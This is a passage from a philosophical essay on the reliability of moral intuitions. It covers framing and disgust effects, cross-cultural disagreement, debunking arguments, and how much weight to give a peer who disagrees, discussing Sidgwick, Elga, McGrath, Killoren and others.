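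McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that Demaree-Cotton's review left out many studies and that her inference is mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong is one of these colleagues, so neither side is neutral. Their statistical objection is sound. Suppose 70% of people approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another. At least 20% would change their verdict with the wording. But if half of all participants would approve only under the first wording and another 30% only under the second, 80% would change, and the difference between the groups would still be 20 points. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the largest share of verdicts that could have stayed the same.

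To find out how many people change their verdicts, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But such studies need a baseline for how often people reverse their verdicts anyway. If 14% of verdicts reverse within a week when almost nothing in the story changes, we can't attribute every reversal after a change of wording to the new wording.

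McDonald and colleagues also combined the published experiments that described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. They found 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect of the wording by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Among experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average *d* was 0.50. It was about the same for students and non-students, and only slightly smaller when no lives were at stake.

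The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because journals are more likely to accept positive results. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a suspicious cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance. When they corrected for the studies that seemed to be missing, the estimated effect fell to *d* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

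To put these figures in Demaree-Cotton's terms, suppose that answers under each wording follow a bell curve, and that people approve of an option when their answer falls above the midpoint between the two averages. If *d* is 0.50, about 60% of people approve under one wording and 40% under the other, a gap of 20 points. If *d* is 0.22, about 54% and 46% approve, a gap of 9 points. Her estimate of 20 points is therefore about what the larger review implies before the correction and about twice what it implies afterwards. McDonald and colleagues' average effect does not support their claim that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, and their point about people who move in opposite directions is a better argument for it.

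Either way, framing effects, like Ruth's reversals, give us only a minimum rate of error, so it is misleading to call intuitions 80% reliable because framing doesn't change 80% of them. If 20 people in 100 would change their verdicts depending on the wording, and people are equally likely to see either wording, at least 10 verdicts in 100 are false on average.

Ten per cent is well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, but real situations may frame a case in several ways at once. A nurse may hear about a patient's chances of survival from one doctor and his chances of dying from another, just after a case that upset her. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that nobody knows how such effects combine. McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes. A rate that is acceptable for a survey answer may be too high for someone deciding whether to end a friendship.

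Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of cases. In one of McDonald and colleagues' comparisons, 207 of the 243 effect sizes came from the disease problem or modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday questions on which people have firm views, and research on whether people judge cases differently in a foreign language gives her some support. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 people. People reading in a foreign language were, on average, slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several (*g* = 0.23, on a scale much like that of *d*). The effect was clearest in dilemmas like the one on the bridge, at 0.32. For everyday moral stories it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from no effect.

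### What happened to disgust

The claim that a passing feeling of disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher has held up much less well than the claims about wording. It became well known through Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiments, which had 45 and 63 participants. The most striking results came from a story about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Dan does nothing wrong, but according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, about a third of those who felt the hypnotic disgust while reading about him thought he had, and one wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something."

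Other psychologists tried to disgust people with film clips, bitter drinks and a foul-smelling spray, or to make them feel clean by having them wash their hands. Many of these experiments had only about 20 people in each group. According to the survey, researchers often failed to show that their method had made anyone feel disgusted, and several direct replications failed. The results also look heavily selected for publication, and its author concludes that they don't support a real effect.

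In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin published a meta-analysis of 50 studies, some unpublished, of whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.11), and it disappeared when they allowed for publication bias (−0.01). McDonald and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that the effect is weaker than many moral psychologists have claimed.

The people who condemned Dan may still have been reacting to their disgust, since hypnosis is a stronger method than a smell in the room. But someone worried about her own verdicts now has little reason to ask whether a dirty room influenced them, and more reason to ask whether she would have reached them if the story had been worded differently. Sinnott-Armstrong can no longer rely on one of the most vivid illustrations of his argument, but the effects of wording are better evidence for it.

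### Judges in different countries

Even if each person's verdicts were stable, people in different places might still disagree. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues compared people's judgments about the switch, the man on the bridge, and a third case in which the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the ordinary switch case and least often when it meant pushing the man. But the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries, and it tended to be lower where people find it hard to replace old relationships with new ones.

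The participants were volunteers on a website, so they did not represent their countries, but a pattern that appears in all 42 countries is unlikely to be due to who took part. People everywhere seem to respond to some of the same features. That doesn't settle whether either verdict is correct, because two people can agree that pushing is worse than diverting but disagree about whether diverting is wrong.

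Smaller differences within a country can be just as hard to interpret. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) discusses Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the United States. White Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified". Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from invented job applicants. One applicant had been convicted of accidentally killing a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

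Critics have asked whether this is a disagreement about what is permissible. An employer can think the killing was wrong and still be quick to forgive it. Someone who calls a punch "extremely justified" may agree with a Northerner who calls it justified, and only feel more strongly.

Even when two groups give opposite verdicts, they may differ only in their circumstances or their factual beliefs. Two societies could both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, yet differ over infanticide because only one of them faces famine, in which case they would be judging different acts. People who disagree about abortion may agree about what matters morally and disagree only about whether a fetus feels pain. If all moral disagreement were like this, we could learn little from it about anyone's moral intuitions.

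John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and others think some moral disagreement does not come from disagreement about the facts. They cite a study in which Kaiping Peng and colleagues described a town where a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder, so the authorities frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference between the groups' answers.

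This is better evidence of moral disagreement than the research on honour, but the students may have differed over things the questions did not cover, such as whether the truth would come out or how far people can trust officials who lie. Fitzpatrick points out that the two groups also had something in common, since the Chinese students blamed somebody for what happened to the innocent man and so apparently thought he had been wronged. Perhaps both groups cared about his liberty and about peace in the town, but weighed them differently. This gives only limited reassurance to a judge who has to reach a verdict on the framing, because she still has to weigh the two correctly.

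Killoren mentions a case that is harder to explain by disagreement about facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt reported in 1954 that Hopi children tortured their pet birds and that neither they nor their elders seemed to see anything wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual disagreement but found none, since the Hopi seemed well aware that birds feel pain. He was one observer of one community, and he may have misread what people thought. But if he was right, these Hopi saw nothing wrong with an act much like torturing a cat for fun, which McMahan's readers judge to be wrong.

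Fitzpatrick thinks most everyday moral judgments are quick, automatic responses, shaped by norms that people picked up from those around them. Differences between these responses don't show what people would think after examining their views by reflective equilibrium, so he thinks they pose little threat to moral realism. This may well protect the claim that there are moral facts, but it doesn't help someone who relies on intuition alone, because she never carries out that examination. If her intuitions come from local norms, she has to wonder how they would have differed if she had grown up elsewhere.

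### What do the causes of an intuition show?

Counting reversals and disagreements can show that some verdicts are false, but not which ones. Some philosophers hope to identify the false ones by finding out what produces them. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered trolley cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people thought about pushing the man off the bridge, and areas associated with reasoning were more active when they thought about the switch. The few who approved of the push took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

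Peter Singer concluded from this that philosophers should not reject theories such as utilitarianism for conflicting with intuitions like the one about the bridge. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. A strong aversion to such violence would have helped our ancestors survive, but they could not have evolved a similar aversion to killing by flipping a switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that has been possible for only two hundred years.

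Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, argues that Singer's question confuses why people believe something with why it is true. Someone's schooling can explain why she believes that the earth is round, but not why it is round. Likewise, the age of a method of killing may explain why people condemn the push without being what makes the push wrong, if it is wrong. Someone can accept Singer's historical account and agree that the age of the method is irrelevant, but still think that some other difference between the cases matters.

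Tersman then considers two ways to improve the argument. The first is to treat strong emotion as a distorting factor, like drink in a man who says he has seen a UFO. Some evidence suggests that gut feelings mislead people in unfamiliar surroundings, so an experienced mountain guide's hunches may be worthless in the Australian bush. But researchers could learn this about guides because they could check where the paths led. Emotion may also help a moral judge, since without empathy she might fail to notice whose interests are at stake. Killoren adds that heart surgery disgusts him but does not seem wrong, while pushing the man does seem wrong, so his feelings about the two must differ somehow. Perhaps only the second feeling is evidence about morality.

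Singer also needs the contrary verdict to come from something better than emotion. Greene argues that it comes from deliberation, which tends to lead people to favour the act with the best consequences. If he is right, fewer people should accept the sacrifice when experimenters distract or rush them. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined experiments of this kind with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, even for dilemmas like the one on the bridge. The brain scans may still be accurate, but this result leaves less reason to regard one verdict as a reflex and the other as a product of reasoning.

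The second version, which Tersman thinks is stronger, uses a debunking explanation, which accounts for a piece of evidence without implying that what it supports is true or even likely. In his example, a court convicted Christer Pettersson of murdering Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, mainly because Palme's widow had picked him out of a line-up. An appeal court acquitted him after finding that she had earlier received information that pointed to him. She might well have picked him whether or not he was guilty, so her choice was no longer good evidence, though he could still have been guilty. Similarly, if evolution would have made us condemn the push whether or not it was wrong, our condemning it may not be evidence that it was wrong.

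Singer's argument may also undermine beliefs that utilitarians rely on. Natural selection may equally explain why people think that pain is bad or that five deaths are worse than one. Tersman argues that if debunking explanations discredit intuitions in general, they threaten rational argument in ethics, whatever method a philosopher uses.

Sharon Street accepts that the problem is general and attributes it to moral realism. She thinks natural selection favoured some moral judgments over others because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce. She finds this much more plausible than the explanation that it favoured them because they were true. The judgment that one ought to feed one's children, for example, would have helped people reproduce whether or not it was true. Street concludes that if moral truths were independent of our attitudes,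 as realists hold, we could not know them, and she takes this as a reason to reject realism.

Killoren grants the second explanation and asks what it implies for Jeb and the coin. We may be unable to know who will win a close election, but a guess based on the latest polls is better than a coin toss. Intuition could likewise be better than a coin even if it never amounted to knowledge. Even if natural selection did not favour true moral judgments, intuition could be right most of the time if something else explained both the judgments and the moral facts. Perhaps cooperation helped our ancestors survive and is also a large part of what makes acts right. Killoren does not claim to know of any such link. He admits that natural selection gives us no reason to expect intuitions to be reliable, but says this does not give us a reason to think them worthless.

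He thinks the same is true of any natural process that psychologists might discover, since its verdicts would be the ones that already seem right to us. He considers an apparent exception, a demon who knows the moral truth and feeds us false intuitions. We would have reason to distrust those intuitions because the demon aims at error, but descriptions of emotions or natural selection include no such aim.

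Killoren's reply is persuasive about causes that affect all our intuitions in the same way, but less so about causes that can vary while the act stays the same. Each answer to the disease problem may seem right to the person who gives it, but if she compares both versions and finds that the word "die" reversed her verdict, the two answers will not seem right together. She can then tell that her judgment went wrong without knowing which programme is better. By contrast, if one of Greene's participants learns that she condemned the push because it involved laying hands on someone, she has discovered a difference between two acts and still has to decide whether it matters.

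## Why does disagreement with other people give grounds for doubt?

Suppose Ruth tells a colleague, Clare, about the friend who plans to read her teenage son's diary. Clare doesn't know the family and has nothing to gain from her answer, and the plan seems fine to her. She doesn't point out anything Ruth has missed, so Ruth learns how the plan seems to someone else but nothing new about the diary, the boy or his mother.

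If Clare judges such cases better than chance, her view is some evidence that the plan is permissible, much as a second thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature even for someone who has read the first. It also gives Ruth more reason to doubt her own judgment. Before they spoke, Ruth knew only that she might be wrong, as anyone might be about anything. Since the plan can't be both wrong and permissible, she now knows that either she or Clare has made a mistake.

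### Sidgwick on a conflict between two minds

The last of Sidgwick's four tests for self-evident claims treats disagreement as a reason for doubt. Crisp (2018) calls this test non-dissensus in *The Methods of Ethics*, a paper named after Sidgwick's main book. Sidgwick argues that truth is the same for every mind, so when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person's judgment than my own, I should be neutral when I compare the two. Sidgwick describes affirming a claim when he considers it by itself and returning to neutrality when he remembers that someone denies it, so he does not expect the intuition to disappear.

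Sidgwick makes the point more bluntly in *Further on the criteria of truth and error*, an essay included in a 2000 collection of his work. When someone contradicts them, most people decide at once that the other person is mistaken. Sidgwick thinks a philosopher can't do this unless he can prove independently that the other person is worse at recognising truth in general, or truth of this kind. Otherwise he must accept some loss of confidence. So Ruth can't dismiss Clare as a bad judge of family privacy just because she thinks Clare is wrong about the diary, since the diary is what they disagree about. Sidgwick adds that both sides may be wrong. If one person thinks a mother must read the diary and another thinks she must not, both are mistaken if she may do either.

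Sidgwick's condition is easy to meet. Ruth only needs to have no more reason to suspect Clare of error than to suspect herself, which may be true even if Clare is a stranger. She doesn't need evidence that Clare judges as well as she does.

Mogensen (2016) argues in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* that we trust our own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, so we have to extend the same trust to other people's and suspend judgment when fundamental intuitions conflict. Ruth has no record of past successes, so if she can trust her intuition without one, she can't dismiss Clare's because Clare lacks one. Once Ruth knows about both impressions, the fact that one of them is hers is no reason to think it is the true one. Huemer could reply that, on his principle, Ruth's justification comes from how things seem to *her*, but this explains only why she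 was entitled to her view before she asked Clare.

Crisp accepts Sidgwick's test and concludes that people have a little moral knowledge, about matters on which most of them agree. He applies the test mainly to philosophers' principles. In *Intuitionism and Disagreement* he objects that Audi's account of self-evidence can't support a specific theory such as Ross's, which Audi favours. Philosophers agree about some moral claims, but people who are equally well placed to judge disagree about the principles underlying them. Crisp thinks someone should suspend judgment about an intuition if such people deny it. So Ruth would not escape the problem by adopting Ross's list of duties, because many philosophers reject it after studying it as carefully as Ross did.

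### How often is each judge right?

We can work out how much confidence Ruth should lose if we assume something about how well she and Clare judge. Let *r* be the probability that Ruth is right about a case of this kind and *s* the probability that Clare is. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Ruth alone is right with probability *r*(1 − *s*), and Clare alone with probability *s*(1 − *r*). When they disagree, the probability that Ruth is right is therefore

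*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)].

| Ruth's reliability | Clare's reliability | Cases on which they disagree | Disagreements in which Ruth is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

If *r* and *s* are equal, the answer is always one half. Suppose the two women judge 100 cases and each gets about 90 right. On average, both are right in about 81 cases and both are wrong in about 1. They disagree in the other 18, and each is right in about 9 of those. Better judges disagree less often, but when two equally good judges disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Ruth was entitled to be 90% confident before she heard from Clare, and she should now be 50% confident.

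If Ruth is right 90% of the time and Clare only 70%, then in 100 cases only Ruth is right in 27 and only Clare is right in 7. Ruth is therefore right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or about 79%. She can keep her view but should hold it less firmly. Her confidence should stay at 90% only if Clare is right half the time.

Real people's errors are rarely independent, because people who grew up in the same place often share the same blind spots. If two judges are equally reliable, each is still equally likely to be right when they disagree. For example, if each is right about 90 cases out of 100, and they are both right about the same 85, each is right alone about 5. Shared errors do matter when one judge is more reliable. If Ruth is 90% reliable and Clare is 70% reliable, Ruth could be right in as few as 75% of their disagreements. She could also be right in all of them, for example if Clare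 had learned everything she knows about such cases from Ruth.

The figure of one half is also an average over all their disagreements. Suppose Ruth and Clare are equally good at recognising right and wrong acts, and they know that nine in ten plans of this kind are permissible. Their verdicts on the diary then cancel out, which leaves a 90% chance that the plan is permissible, as Clare thinks. But for moral questions, a figure like nine in ten would itself have to come from someone's moral judgment.

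No one has measured *r* or *s* for moral questions either, but people can count how often they disagree. Suppose Ruth and Clare give opposite verdicts on 40 of 100 cases. One of them is wrong about each of those 40, and they may both be wrong about some of the others. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, whatever the moral truth is and whether or not their errors are independent. They might each be wrong 20% of the time. If Ruth believes she is wrong only 5% of the time, she has to believe Clare is wrong at least 35% of the time, and she needs some reason for dividing the errors that way.

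Even one disagreement should slightly lower Ruth's opinion of her own judgment. Suppose she thinks that she and Clare are each equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, two good judges disagree on 18% of cases and any other pair on 50%. After a single disagreement, the probability that Ruth is a good judge falls from 50% to about 40%, and so does the probability that Clare is. Ruth should therefore trust her other verdicts about family privacy slightly less, including those she has never discussed with anyone.

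### Who counts as an epistemic peer?

Philosophers now usually discuss disagreement between epistemic peers, or equally good judges. On the equal weight view, a peer's judgment deserves as much weight as one's own. Killoren measures confidence from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If Ruth's confidence that a plan is wrong is 0.9 and her peer Clare's is 0.1, the equal weight view implies that Ruth should move to 0.5, which is suspension of judgment. According to *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, Adam Elga and David Christensen think people should adjust their beliefs when they find that a peer disagrees, while Thomas Kelly and Jennifer Lackey think it can be rational not to.

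These philosophers do not all mean the same thing by "peer". Killoren compares three definitions and adapts each to intuitions. By Elga's definition, Ruth considers Clare a peer if, before hearing Clare's intuition about the diary, she thinks Clare is as likely as she is to have a correct one. The timing matters because otherwise Ruth could lower her opinion of anyone as soon as they disagreed with her. By Kelly's definition, which Davia and Palmira use, two people are peers if their virtues and faults as judges equip them equally well to answer the question. By the third definition, they are peers if they are equally reliable, whatever they think of each other.

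The definition of a peer matters when someone misjudges another person. Suppose Clare speaks so well that Ruth takes her for an equal, though Clare's intuitions about families are hardly more reliable than chance. If Ruth should give equal weight to the views of anyone she considers a peer, she should give it to Clare's, even if her reasons for thinking so highly of Clare are silly. If she should instead give equal weight to the views of anyone who really is a peer, she may have to give it to those of a surly neighbour whose excellent judgment she has no way of knowing about. Killoren finds both results awkward and avoids them by applying the equal weight view only to people whom one *correctly* considers peers.

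The definition in terms of virtues has another difficulty, which Killoren illustrates with an example adapted from Christensen. Two people who seem equally intelligent and careful multiply 376 by 215. One gets 80,840 and the other gets 2. The first person should obviously ignore the second answer, but it is hard to say which virtue the second person lacks.

The arithmetic above depends on the judges' actual reliability, which Ruth can only estimate. Clare's virtues are easier to estimate, because Ruth can see whether Clare has understood the facts and kept her temper without first deciding which of Clare's verdicts are true. But no one has shown how closely these virtues correlate with having true moral intuitions. So Ruth is largely guessing whether Clare is her peer about family privacy, and she has no better evidence for guessing in her own favour than Clare does.

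### Ann and Beth

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), McGrath uses Elga's definition to argue that many people who disagree about moral questions should consider each other peers. She imagines two women, Ann and Beth, on opposite sides of American politics. One thinks abortion is abhorrent in most circumstances, and the other thinks it is permissible in most. In a passage Killoren quotes, McGrath observes that we would expect them to agree about countless other moral claims, such as that slavery is abhorrent, that it is wrong to hurt people for one's own amusement, and that there is something wrong with lying. McGrath thinks this agreement gives Ann reason to believe that Beth is about as likely as she is to get the hard questions right. If so, Ann should consider Beth a peer, and the equal weight view requires her to give Beth's opinion about abortion the same weight as her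 own. Elga himself does not think his view leads to moral scepticism.

Agreement about easy cases is weaker evidence than it seems that two people judge hard cases equally well. Anna and Boris, the two judges who each scored 98 on a test of easy cases, would have agreed about almost all of them, though only Anna noticed what a dying patient wanted. Ann and Beth might likewise agree about slavery and cruelty but differ greatly in how well they judge abortion. This does not help Ann keep her confidence, however, because her verdicts on easy cases are no better a guide to how well she herself judges abortion. The evidence may not show that Beth is her equal, but it gives Ann no reason to think that she is the better judge, or that Beth is.

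McGrath concludes more broadly that our controversial moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, explains that McGrath relies on Sidgwick's condition, which public controversy alone does not meet. Many people deny that evolution occurred, but someone who knows that biologists agree it did has good reason to think those people are mistaken. McGrath thinks nobody can appeal to experts in this way about abortion, because we can't tell who the moral experts are, and moral philosophers still disagree after studying such questions at length. Sherman replies that we might have reason to think some people more likely to be mistaken even if we could not identify any experts.

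Sherman accepts some form of the equal weight view but doubts that everyone is his peer. He points out that someone who held the view and regarded everyone as a peer would become less confident about some moral questions but could become more confident about others. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were divided most evenly about abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, so if Sherman regarded them all as peers and as equally confident, he should more or less suspend judgment on both. But a large majority said that human cloning is wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with it, so he would have to become highly confident of the opposite without having learned anything new about cloning.

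Killoren agrees that a person should consider the judgments of all their peers, so Beth's disagreement alone may not be enough to change Ann's mind. If Ann knows nine other peers who share her opinion, ten people hold it and only Beth disagrees. To suspend judgment, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion ten times the weight of anyone else's. It is strange that Beth's opinion should matter less to Ann the more people Ann knows, but Killoren thinks this is hard to avoid on the equal weight view.

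### A majority in favour of slavery

Killoren uses this kind of counting to build a four-premise argument that intuition is no better than Matt's coin, though he does not accept the argument himself.

1. If intuition is better than a coin, then some of my intuitions give me reason to stop being neutral about a moral question.
2. Your intuitions count for as much as mine unless there is some reason to give them less weight.
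3. There is no such reason if I correctly consider you my peer or my superior.
4. Most of my peers and superiors have the intuition that slavery was permissible in cases typical of the American South before the Civil War.

The conclusion is that if intuition is more reliable than a coin flip, I should be more than 50% confident that slavery was permissible in those cases. Strictly, this requires further assumptions, including that I can know the fourth premise is true and that I have no evidence about slavery except intuitions. Killoren gets the last assumption from No Alternatives, his claim that intuition is the only source of information about morality.

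He is highly confident that slavery was wrong and that this confidence is justified. If the premises were true, he says, he would have to give up the claim that intuition is more reliable than a coin flip. But his confidence about slavery would then be unjustified, because if intuition is worthless and is the only source of moral information, nobody has better reason to think slavery wrong than to think it permissible. So someone who is sure that slavery was wrong because it seems wrong to her has to find a false premise.

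Killoren eventually rejects the third premise, the equal weight view. The fourth premise may seem easier to attack, and he supports it only with what he calls a "quick-and-dirty argument". Slavery seemed permissible to most people for most of history, and the intuition that it is wrong is fairly recent. Unless those people were worse judges on average, most of my peers and superiors accepted slavery too. Defenders of slavery could be consistent and know the relevant facts, as Killoren argued about the slave-owner and his mother, so it is hard to show that they were worse judges without assuming that slavery is wrong.

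Perhaps people who accepted slavery were never a majority. Killoren notes that the world's population grew enormously in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when opposition to slavery was spreading. This supports the suggestion only if opponents of slavery in the last two centuries outnumber everyone who accepted it in all the centuries before. He also suggests that people in slave societies may have kept slaves for profit even though it seemed wrong to them, or would have if they had let themselves think about it.

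Sherman gives better reasons for doubt. The surviving opinions are mostly those of powerful people, who were the most likely to benefit from slavery, and in some places slaves outnumbered everyone else. New World slavery was also unusually brutal, so people who accepted other forms of slavery might not have accepted it. He thinks false information about race did more to make slavery seem acceptable than Killoren recognizes.

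The fourth premise is therefore a conjecture about people no one can now ask. But the argument does not depend on slavery. Sherman thinks that most people in the world today probably oppose same-sex marriage. Someone to whom same-sex marriage seems perfectly permissible could count those people as her peers and conclude, by the same argument, that it is probably wrong. She may find this almost as hard to accept as the conclusion about slavery, and she could not avoid it by pointing out that historians are unsure what people thought about slavery in 1800.

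### Does it help to think again?

Ruth may respond to Clare by thinking about the diary again. She imagines the boy finding out, tries to see the plan as Clare does, and still finds it wrong. Many people would say she has now done enough. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, calls their view moral self-containment. On this view, other people can give Ruth reasons she had not thought of, and their disagreement can prompt her to reconsider, but once she has done so, she may ignore the fact that they still disagree. He distinguishes this from moral isolationism, the cruder view that Ruth should disregard what other people tell her about morality.

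Nguyen rejects both views. He thinks that if Clare is thoughtful and decent, her disagreement gives Ruth a reason to doubt herself, even after Ruth has examined every argument and even if Ruth can't understand how Clare could think as she does. People readily accept this in other subjects. If two accountants add up the same column and get different totals, neither can settle the matter by saying she has checked her own addition. Nguyen calls it corroboration when someone else's result agrees with ours and discorroboration when it does not.

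Judging the same cases twice can expose a passing mood but not a settled prejudice, and Ruth's second look at the diary has the same limits. The woman who learned to overlook servants might find out more about her judgment from a visitor's shock at the sick maid's dismissal than from reconsidering the dismissal herself for a week.

Nguyen applies his argument to what he calls unsecured judgments, those that no one has proved from self-evident grounds. Intuitions about particular cases are unsecured, but so are many judgments people reach by applying a principle. It may be self-evident that three inches is longer than two, but someone comparing two flowers by eye can still misjudge which is longer. Similarly, a person who knows that humiliating people is wrong may misjudge whether a joke would humiliate someone. She too can learn from other people's disagreement, even if nobody disputes her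 principle.

When Ruth becomes less sure of herself, as Nguyen wants, she is using Clare's verdict to check her own judgment, because she wants to get the answer right and takes responsibility for it. She is not letting Clare make up her mind. People find McGrath's vegetarian odd because he did let someone else decide, giving up meat because his wife told him it was wrong. Nguyen agrees that complete moral obedience is objectionable, as when a soldier unthinkingly follows orders.

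Nguyen also thinks that people who doubt themselves should act with more restraint. This makes sense for someone about to do something that may be gravely wrong. In the earlier example, a person who thought that doing a wrongful act was ten times as bad as failing to do a rightful one needed to be about 91% sure before acting. If she was 95% sure, then learned that an equally good judge disagreed, her confidence would fall to 50% and she should not go ahead. But restraint can also be wrong. If a nurse suspects that a colleague is mistreating patients but says nothing because another nurse sees no harm in it, the patients may continue to suffer.

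Nguyen acknowledges that we often admire moral heroes for their conviction rather than their humility. An early abolitionist who lost heart whenever respectable neighbours disagreed with him might have achieved very little. This is a drawback of taking disagreement seriously, but many defenders of slavery had just as much conviction. Someone who sets disagreement aside whenever she feels sure will do so whether she is right, like the abolitionist, or wrong, like his opponents.

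### When both sides have only an intuition

Disagreement is a harder problem for people who judge without principles. Sidgwick called their approach "perceptional" intuitionism, the view that each person should do what she thinks right in each case as it arises. Crisp explains that Sidgwick rejected it because most people find that their intuitions about particular cases do not cover every question, change over time and often conflict with other people's. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick says that reflective people who notice such discrepancies naturally appeal to general rules.

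Suppose a woman and a man disagree about boiling a lobster alive. She thinks it is wrong because it causes suffering without good reason. He thinks it is permissible because only creatures that can speak deserve moral consideration. She can point out that his principle would also permit hurting babies. If he had not noticed this and can't accept it, she has found a mistake in his reasoning without assuming that she is right about lobsters. Or they may discover that they disagree only about whether lobsters feel pain, and can ask a biologist.

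Ruth and Clare can do less. Ruth can still draw Clare's attention to the details of the case, and a particularist would encourage her to. If Clare did not know that the boy had begged his mother never to read the diary, she may change her mind when she hears about it. But suppose she already knew this and the plan still seems fine to her. Neither woman has a premise from which the other could work out that she is mistaken. Each can only report how the plan strikes her. A third person who heard both reports and had no view of his own about diaries would have no more reason to believe Ruth than to believe Clare.

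People who have principles may end up in the same position. A follower of Ross who thinks that a promise counts in itself, and a utilitarian who thinks that only its consequences matter, can trace their disagreement to those principles and find that each principle seems true to one of them and false to the other. Disagreement of this kind leads Crisp to suspend judgment. But many arguments end before they reach that point, because someone turns out to have a fact wrong or to have made a bad inference. Ruth and Clare can discover a factual mistake but rarely a bad inference, since neither inferred her verdict from anything.

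Ruth does have one advantage over the first judge. She can give up her verdict on the diary and keep her grounds for her verdicts about other families, because they don't depend on it. If the first judge stops trusting her principle about suffering, she loses her argument for every verdict she deduced from it. But if Ruth's disagreements with Clare show that she often misjudges family privacy, she should be less confident of her verdicts about other families too. Once she and Clare have told each other everything they have to say about the diary, Ruth can keep her original confidence only if she has a second-order reason to think that Clare is more likely to be mistaken.

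## When may a judge give less weight to those who disagree?

Suppose Ruth discovers that Clare misheard her and thought they were discussing a school reading log. Ruth can then ignore Clare's verdict, because it was never about the boy's private diary. If Clare reads her own daughter's diary every week, Ruth has some reason to discount the verdict, since Clare could hardly condemn the plan without condemning herself. Clare might also have missed a fact, for example that the boy had begged his mother to leave the diary alone. Ruth can recognise any of these faults without assuming that the plan is wrong.

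She needs a reason of this kind because the disagreement itself can't give her one. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who judge the outcomes of a long series of races and then compare their answers, without ever learning the results. Suppose you thought yourself 70% likely to be right whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that your friend often gave a different answer. Elga calls this absurd and says that, unless you already had a reason to think yourself the better judge, you should think that each of you is equally likely to be right.

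Elga says a judge can find such a reason by asking, before she thinks about a case, how likely she would be to be right if she and the other person disagreed in certain circumstances. If she knows that a friend can't think straight in hot weather, she may expect to be right in 80% of their disagreements during a heatwave. When one arises, she should be 80% confident that the friend is the one who is mistaken. If she has already thought about the case, Elga says she should set that thinking aside and ask what she would conclude from everything else she knows.

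Astonishment at another person's answer can be a reason to give it less weight. Someone who multiplies 376 by 215 can ignore a friend who gets 2, since anyone who gets such an absurd result has probably slipped. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has turned out to be wrong in about half of their past disputes of this sort, neither has reason to favour their own answer. Clare and Ruth may be equally astonished by each other's verdicts, and nobody has ever settled their disputes the way a calculator settles a dispute about multiplication.

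### A defender of slavery with nothing to gain

Ruth's grounds for discounting Clare also apply to many defenders of slavery. McGrath thinks that people should generally regard each other as peers on controversial moral questions, but Sherman quotes her agreeing with the philosopher Nathan King that the abolitionists were an exception. They had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman points out that we already know financial interests distort people's views on other subjects.

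A judge may also give less weight to people who are ignorant of relevant facts. Killoren grants that someone who approves of slavery largely because he thinks black people have the minds of farm animals is no peer of someone who knows better. However, a false belief is a good reason to discount a verdict only if it helps to explain it. If a slave-owner would still defend slavery after someone corrected his mistakes, those mistakes don't explain why he disagrees.

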